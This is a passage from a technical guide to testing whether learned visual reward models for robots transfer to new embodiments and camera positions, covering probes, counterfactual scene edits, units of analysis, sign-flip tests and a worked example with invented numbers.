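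This conclusion depends on the classifier. *Measuring Cross-Embodiment Transfer Without Fooling Yourself* describes a case in which a linear probe, which can only draw flat boundaries between the robots, identified the right one of three bodies with an accuracy of 0.396. Guessing would give 0.333, so the embeddings seemed to contain almost no information about the body. But a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can draw irregular boundaries, reached 0.983 on the same embeddings. This can happen when one robot's embeddings form a ring around another's, because a few simple rules about each coordinate can separate the two groups even though no straight line can.

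High accuracy can also mislead. The preprint examined a released policy model with recordings of five robots from Open X-Embodiment. A random forest identified the robot perfectly from every layer of the network, but it did equally well from the original images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20. The five datasets came from different laboratories, with different cameras and backgrounds, so a few patches of colour were enough to tell them apart, and the probe may have identified the room rather than the robot.

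A tester can build a similar baseline for a learned reward by fitting a simple progress model to 8 × 8 images of the training robots and running it on the held-out robot. If this model does as well as the learned reward, the test requires little more than the rough arrangement of colours. The reward may still have learned more than that, but the test can't show it.

Even a valid identity probe doesn't show that the reward uses the robot's identity. Take a distance-to-goal reward with embeddings of two numbers. The first number, x, rises with progress, and the second is 0 for a stick and 1 for a gripper. If the goal is at (4, 0), the squared distance for the gripper is

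(4 − x)² + 1.

A probe can identify the gripper perfectly from the second number. But the extra 1 is the same in every gripper image, so it can't change which policy is best when all attempts have the same length. A reward that used only the first number would not depend on the body at all. If the second number instead rose from 0 to 1 as the gripper opened its arms, closing them would improve the score, and the policy might learn to keep them shut. The probe would be perfect or nearly perfect for all three rewards, but only the last would interfere with learning.

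Removing identity information and measuring the effect on action prediction is also inconclusive. In the preprint, removing the directions that a linear probe used to identify the robot made the remaining features worse at predicting the robot's actions. But removing other directions with the same total variance, chosen without regard to the robot's body, made prediction even worse. The first result was therefore not evidence that action prediction depended on the robot's identity.

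The preprint studied the features of policies, so its conclusions may not apply to rewards, but its advice on method does. A tester should use a strong nonlinear probe, run it on the raw images as well, and treat the result as a reason to investigate further.

### Changing one feature of the scene at a time

The direct way to test whether a reward uses a visual feature is to change that feature and score the scene again. As Liang and colleagues note, ordinary recordings contain few cases in which the task and its usual cues do not occur together, so the tester usually has to create them. Each changed image should show the held-out robot and differ from its original in only one respect.

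| Change | Correct response | What the wrong response suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the robot | Same score | The score depends on the body or its pose |
| Change the background or lighting | Same score | The score depends on the scene's appearance |
| Recolour the objects | Same score, unless the task specifies a colour | The score depends on familiar colours |
| Move the goal marker away from the objects | Lower score | The score depends on a fixed part of the image |
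| Move the marker and the objects together | Same score | The score depends on a fixed part of the image |
| Undo the task but keep its colours in place | Lower score | The score depends on the pattern of colours |

In a simulator, the tester can save a state and render it again with each change. On a real table, the camera should stay fixed while someone swaps the objects or the tablecloth. Digital editing is quicker but leaves marks that may affect the reward. For example, the score may fall just because a grey patch covering the robot makes the image look odd. The tester can check this by placing a patch of the same size over an empty part of the table. Hiding the robot works only if its position isn't part of the task. If a gripper is still holding a toy above a towel, hiding the gripper removes the evidence that the task is unfinished.

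Suppose two rewards, A and B, both appear to transfer to a held-out gripper in X-MAGICAL. The tester saves 100 states in which the gripper has put all three blocks in the zone and renders five versions of each. Any difference in score between versions of a state then comes from the change to the image, as with the paired scenes in *XEWorld*. The average scores below are invented.

| Version of the same state | True score | Reward A | Reward B |
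|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Gripper hidden | 1 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Blocks recoloured | 1 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Blocks moved out of the zone | 0 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Blocks moved out, patches of their colour painted in the zone | 0 | 0.15 | 0.88 |

In the original colours, rewards A and B are equally good at separating a finished task from an unfinished one. Moving the blocks out lowers both scores by 0.86, and hiding the gripper barely changes either. Recolouring the blocks lowers A by 0.04, about 5% of the drop from moving them out, but lowers B by 0.61, or 71%. Painted patches raise A only from 0.08 to 0.15, but raise B from 0.06 to 0.88, close to its score for the finished task. B therefore comes close to just counting pixels of the original block colours, and its transfer to the gripper holds only in scenes where those colours mark the blocks.

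The tester should repeat the changes with a training agent, such as the short stick, in place of the gripper. If recolouring lowers B by about 0.6 for both agents, B depends on colour regardless of the body. If B falls by about 0.6 with the gripper but only 0.1 with the stick, the drop comes mainly from combining the new body with the new colours. A new body and a new camera position can interact in the same way.

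B might still train a policy in the recoloured scene. If recoloured blocks score 0.31 inside the zone and 0.05 outside it, the finished task still scores higher, as it did in the grid world with two goals. To check, the tester can train new gripper policies on the frozen reward in both the original and the recoloured scene, keeping the policy's inputs unchanged. Training policies on the ground-truth reward in both scenes as well would show whether the recoloured scene is harder for some other reason. If the ground-truth policies deliver 90% of the blocks in both scenes while B's policies fall from 85% to 30%, the dependence on colour has made B worse for training as well as changing its scores.

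## Deciding whether the results show transfer

If the claim is that the reward works for new embodiments, the sample size is the number of held-out embodiments, because attempts by one robot share its body and its reward and so tend to succeed or fail together. With four held-out embodiments and five seeds each, as in XIRL's experiments, 50 evaluation attempts per seed would give 1,000 scored attempts but a sample size of four.

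### What counts as an independent observation

What an experiment should repeat depends on the claim. Repeated attempts with one trained policy show how reliable that policy is, and training with several random seeds shows how much the result varies between training runs. A claim about new embodiments needs results from several embodiments, and the same applies to camera positions.

Suppose the true scores of different embodiments have a standard deviation of σ_E, and the scores of different seeds on one embodiment have a standard deviation of σ_S. With n embodiments and m seeds each, the standard error of the average score is

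SE = √(σ_E²/n + σ_S²/(nm)).

If the standard deviation is 15 percentage points between embodiments (σ_E) and 10 between seeds (σ_S), four embodiments with five seeds each give a standard error of 7.8 points. Running 50 seeds on each of the four takes ten times the computation and lowers the error only to 7.5. Using eight embodiments with five seeds each lowers it to 5.5. Someone who treated the original 20 runs as independent would report about 4.0, roughly half the correct value.

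Running several seeds can also miss variation that comes from training the reward. If an experimenter trains one reward and then five policies on it, the spread of the results doesn't show how much a second reward trained the same way would differ from the first. A claim about the reward-learning method requires retraining the reward too.

*Neither Morphological Similarity nor Data Diversity Governs Policy Transfer Across Robot Bodies* (2026) shows how much a p-value can depend on whether seeds or embodiments are the units of analysis. In a control experiment with three robot arms, policies gained more from a network trained on the same arm than from one trained on a different arm. This held for all ten seeds. The p-value was 0.0006 with seeds as the units and about 0.16 with arms as the units. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference.)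 The preprint reports both figures and uses the seed-level one only to show that its test can detect transfer.

Even counting embodiments can overstate the variety tested. X-MAGICAL's three sticks differ only in length, so its four agents arguably represent two designs. Counting camera positions has the same problem when they are only ten degrees apart.

### How the unit changes the interval

Its companion preprint, *Measuring Cross-Embodiment Transfer Without Fooling Yourself*, describes an analysis that used the wrong unit. The researchers tested whether the similarity of two robots' bodies predicts how much a policy for one gains from training on the other. They compared predictions based on the distance between the bodies with predictions based on the target robot alone. They had 42 ordered pairs of robots with three seeds each, and their first analysis treated all 126 results as independent.

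The table shows 95% intervals for the difference in predictive accuracy, measured as a rank correlation. A negative value means that distance predicted less accurately than the target robot alone. The last two rows come from *Neither Morphological Similarity nor Data Diversity Governs Policy Transfer Across Robot Bodies*.

| Unit | Number of units | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair and seed | 126 | −0.46 to −0.14 |
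| Pair | 42 | −0.70 to −0.12 |
| Target robot | 7 | −0.68 to +0.02 |
| Robot, as source or target | 7 | −1.06 to +0.35 |

All 42 pairs come from the same seven robots, so even the pairs aren't independent. The first two intervals suggest that distance is a worse predictor, while the last two are also consistent with it being equally good. None supports the hope that distance would be the better predictor. The choice of unit mattered more in a walking task, where an interval based on 36 results excluded zero, but the interval based on the 12 pairs that produced those results ran from −0.31 to +0.82.

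### The exact sign-flip test

With only a few embodiments, a tester can use a test that doesn't assume normally distributed results. For each embodiment, the tester averages results over seeds and takes the difference between two rewards, such as the transferred reward's result minus the null reward's. If neither reward is better, each difference was equally likely to have had the opposite sign, so with n embodiments there are 2ⁿ equally likely patterns of plus and minus signs. The tester computes the absolute value of the average difference under every pattern. The p-value is the share of patterns for which this value is at least as large as the one actually observed.

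If all n embodiments favour the transferred reward, only two patterns qualify, the real one and its mirror image with every sign reversed. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore

p = 2/2ⁿ.

The smallest p-value the test can give is 0.125 for four embodiments, 0.0625 for five and 0.03125 for six. More seeds or a larger improvement can't lower it. *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the same limit for data in groups, such as villages. At the usual 5% threshold, the test can detect an effect only with six or more groups.

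XIRL's four agents therefore could not have passed at the 5% level, however well they learned. Four successes out of four are still evidence, about as surprising as four coin tosses all landing on the same side. *Robometer* has three test embodiments absent from its training data, which gives a minimum p-value of 0.25. In the simulated part of RoboValue, Liu, Du and colleagues replace one robot with one other, which can't show whether the reward transfers to robots in general. Two camera positions give a minimum p-value of 0.5.

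A one-sided test halves these p-values, so five embodiments would be enough, but the tester must choose the direction before seeing the results. Running several tests increases the number of embodiments needed. With two main tests, the usual Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.025 for each, which takes seven embodiments.

The test assumes that embodiments are independent and that errors are symmetric about zero. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) explains the symmetry assumption for small numbers of groups. One robot with a very large failure can make that symmetry doubtful.

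### Folds that share training data

Leave-one-out results aren't fully independent either. With six embodiments, each reward is trained on five, and any two rewards share four of them. If one robot's videos are misleading, they affect five of the six results.

The same problem occurs in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of a dataset. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated it with 90 data points and 1,000 features. Ordinary intervals missed the true value 31% of the time instead of the intended 10%, and they needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach 10%.

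A correction that Nadeau and Bengio proposed in 2003 replaces the usual variance of an average over K folds, S²/K, with

(1/K + 1/(K − 1)) S².

For six embodiments, this correction makes the standard error 1.48 times as large, but it is only approximate. In the simplest case that *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) analyses, the corrected variance is too large with few folds and too small with many.

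A cleaner design fits one reward to a fixed set of robots and tests it on many others. The result then applies to that one reward, whereas a leave-one-out result applies to the method that produced six slightly different rewards. Testing on many robots is increasingly practical in simulation. *OmniAct*, for example, evaluates policies on 2,000 episodes with randomly generated robots.

### Confidence intervals and shaded curves

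To compute a bootstrap interval over embodiments, the tester first averages each embodiment's scores across seeds. A program then draws n embodiments at random from the n tested, allowing repeats, and averages their scores. It does this 10,000 times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of those averages. This method treats the tested robots as a random sample, although laboratories usually test the robots they own.

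Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow when there are very few embodiments. In *Measuring Cross-Embodiment Transfer Without Fooling Yourself*, one method beat its baseline on five arms with an interval from 0.05 to 0.28. The interval excluded zero, but the sign-flip p-value was 0.0625, so the preprint counted the claim as failed.

The sign-flip test can also produce an interval of all the values that it doesn't reject as the true average. With exactly six embodiments of equal weight, the 95% interval runs from the lowest result to the highest. With five or fewer, it has no finite limits.

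Learning curves can make results look more certain than they are. Zakka and colleagues shaded half a standard deviation on either side of the mean of five seeds. According to the standard formula in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 95% interval for five seeds extends

2.776 × s/√5 ≈ 1.24s

on either side, where s is the standard deviation. That is about two and a half times as wide as the shading, which amounts to an interval of only about 67%. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) advises against plotting standard errors for this reason, since they work like intervals with low confidence.

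Suppose two rewards average 60% and 75%, each with a standard deviation of 12 points over five seeds. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2.5 to +32.5 points, which includes zero. The curves would still look separate on a plot that shades half a standard deviation either side of each mean, because the bands would run from 54% to 66% and from 69% to 81%. The interval also covers only the variation between seeds on one embodiment.

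### Target difficulty and robot class

A robot may do well after transfer because its task is easy. *Neither Morphological Similarity nor Data Diversity Governs Policy Transfer Across Robot Bodies* tested 812 ordered pairs of robots. After transfer from another robot, policies succeeded in 35.4% of attempts on average, while policies trained from scratch on the same demonstrations succeeded in 34.6%. The average gain from transfer was therefore only 0.8 percentage points, which a reader could not tell from the first number alone.

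The preprint also tried to predict which of 29 robots would gain most from training on the other 28. Predictions from 13 features of each body, such as its mass and number of joints, had a rank correlation of 0.762 with the actual gains. Using only whether the robot was an arm gave 0.834, and using only how well it learned from scratch gave 0.697. Arms succeeded only about 12% of the time when trained from scratch and gained a lot from training on the other robots, while walking robots started near 62% and gained almost nothing. Among the 14 arms alone, the best of nine prediction methods reached only 0.25, with an interval from −0.42 to +0.81, so the 13 features had mostly identified the type of robot.

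These results come from policies that copied demonstrations in simulation, so they are only indirect evidence about learned rewards. The normalised score already accounts for easy tasks. But a tester who claims that rewards transfer better to similar bodies should also check whether a class label, or the success of policies trained on the ground-truth reward, predicts the scores as well as body similarity does.

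### How many attempts, seeds and robots

According to a calculation in *RoboLab* (2026), ten attempts at a task leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when a robot policy's success rate is near 50%, and 100 attempts reduce it to about 10. *Physical AI* (2026) puts the number of independent attempts needed to distinguish success rates of 60% and 70% at about 356 per policy.

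Scoring partial progress can reduce the number of attempts needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a test that can stop early and accepts graded scores. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, cites a case in which graded scores settled a comparison in 18 attempts that would have taken 80 if attempts were scored only as success or failure. The survey also repeats advice from earlier protocols to write the success criterion before the run, alternate the policies, and have someone who doesn't know which policy is running score the attempts.

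*CRAX* (2026) ran 20 seeds on each of eight simulated tasks. The 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three because the first three happened to give similar results.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* applies the same reasoning about units to tests on unfamiliar objects. It recommends resampling objects instead of attempts, and estimates that a claim needs 93 objects to be accurate to within ten points. Few laboratories could test 93 real robots, so most claims about new embodiments will have wide confidence intervals.

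The result for each embodiment should appear alongside the average. *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (2025) held out each of seven humanoid robots in turn and tested whether a shared policy could get the held-out robot to stand up after a fall. The policy succeeded 72% of the time on one robot and between 17% and 42% on the other six.

### A complete worked evaluation

In this invented example, six simulated robots with different end-effectors have to move three blocks into a marked zone. For each robot, the experimenter fits a reward to videos of the other five, all filmed from camera A, and freezes it. The experimenter then trains new policies for that robot, computing the reward from images taken by either camera A or camera B, which is in a new position. Each combination of robot and camera has five seeds. The policies receive block positions instead of images, so the choice of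 camera affects only the reward.

Before starting, the experimenter chooses one main test, which compares the transferred reward with the null reward using camera A. The table shows the percentage of blocks delivered, averaged over seeds, and the normalised scores.

| End-effector | Null | Same-embodiment, camera A | Transferred, camera A | Transferred, camera B | Score, camera A | Score, camera B |
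|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stick | 10 | 90 | 82 | 66 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Fork | 10 | 85 | 70 | 55 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Hook | 5 | 85 | 73 | 57 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Scoop | 10 | 90 | 74 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Gripper | 5 | 85 | 61 | 37 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Suction cup | 5 | 80 | 20 | 2 | 0.20 | −0.04 |

For the stick with camera A, the score is (82 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.90. The camera B scores use the same two references, so they include the losses from both the new body and the new camera.

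With camera A, the average score is 0.71. All six robots did better with the transferred reward than with the null reward, so the sign-flip p-value is 0.03125. Resampling embodiments gives an interval from 0.50 to 0.85, and the sign-flip interval is 0.20 to 0.90. If the seeds for each robot had a standard deviation of 0.08, treating all 30 runs as independent would have given an interval from 0.61 to 0.80, which is far too narrow.

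The suction cup did worst, at 0.20. It delivered 80% of blocks when trained with its same-embodiment reward, so the robot can learn the task and the problem is the transfer. Other robots could fall below 0.20. If the six were a random sample, a seventh would have a one in seven chance of doing worse than all of them. So far, the experimenter can say that the method helps on average with robots like these, but not that it works well for every robot.

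With camera B, the average falls to 0.47, and the suction cup does slightly worse than with the null reward. Four of the 64 sign patterns give an average at least as large as the real one, so the p-value is 0.0625. Every robot scores lower with camera B than with camera A, which is good evidence that this camera position is worse for robots like these. Camera B is the only new position tested, so the results give little evidence about others. The experimenter therefore drops the claim about new cameras.

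Next, to check for overlap, the experimenter removes training videos whose block layouts nearly match the test layouts, then retrains the rewards and policies. As a control, the experimenter trains another set of rewards after removing the same number of unrelated videos instead. For the visual check, the experimenter recolours the blocks and trains new policies using the rewards trained without near-duplicates. All these tests use camera A and the original reference results.

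| Test | Average score | Suction cup | Robots above null | Sign-flip p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.71 | 0.20 | 6 of 6 | 0.03125 |
| Unrelated videos removed | 0.70 | 0.19 | 6 of 6 | 0.03125 |
| Near-duplicates removed | 0.60 | 0.14 | 6 of 6 | 0.03125 |
| Near-duplicates removed, blocks recoloured | 0.23 | −0.05 | 5 of 6 | 0.0625 |

Removing near-duplicates lowers the score by 0.11, compared with 0.01 for removing unrelated videos, so overlap accounts for about 0.10 of the original score. Recolouring the blocks then cuts the remaining score by more than half. The policies receive no colour information, so the reward must depend on colour.

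The results support a narrower conclusion than the experimenter's original hypothesis that the reward transfers to new robots and cameras. In this simulated scene, with the original block colours and camera A, rewards trained on five embodiments helped a sixth learn the task. On average, they produced about 60% of the improvement from a same-embodiment reward, but only 14% for the suction cup.

### What each kind of evidence permits

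The table assumes that the test robots and cameras are absent from all of the reward's training data.

| Evidence | Strongest sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| High VOC on successful videos of a new robot | "The scores rise over time in these videos." |
| Successes rank above failures of similar length more often than with null rewards, on one new robot | "The reward can rank recordings of this robot on this task." |
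| Low error and small spread across several new cameras filming the same states | "The reward is accurate from these camera positions." |
| New policies beat the null reward on one new robot, over several seeds | "The reward can train this robot in this scene." |
| The same result on all of four or five new robots | "The reward helped every robot we tested." |
| The same result on all of six or more distinct robots, with an interval and the worst case | "On average, the method helps robots like these in this scene." |
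| The result also holds without near-duplicate training videos | "The method also helps with unfamiliar layouts." |
| The result also holds after changes to colours, background and goal position | "The benefit does not depend on the visual features we changed." |
| The result also holds for new robots filmed from six or more distinct new camera positions | "The method helps robots like these from camera positions like these." |
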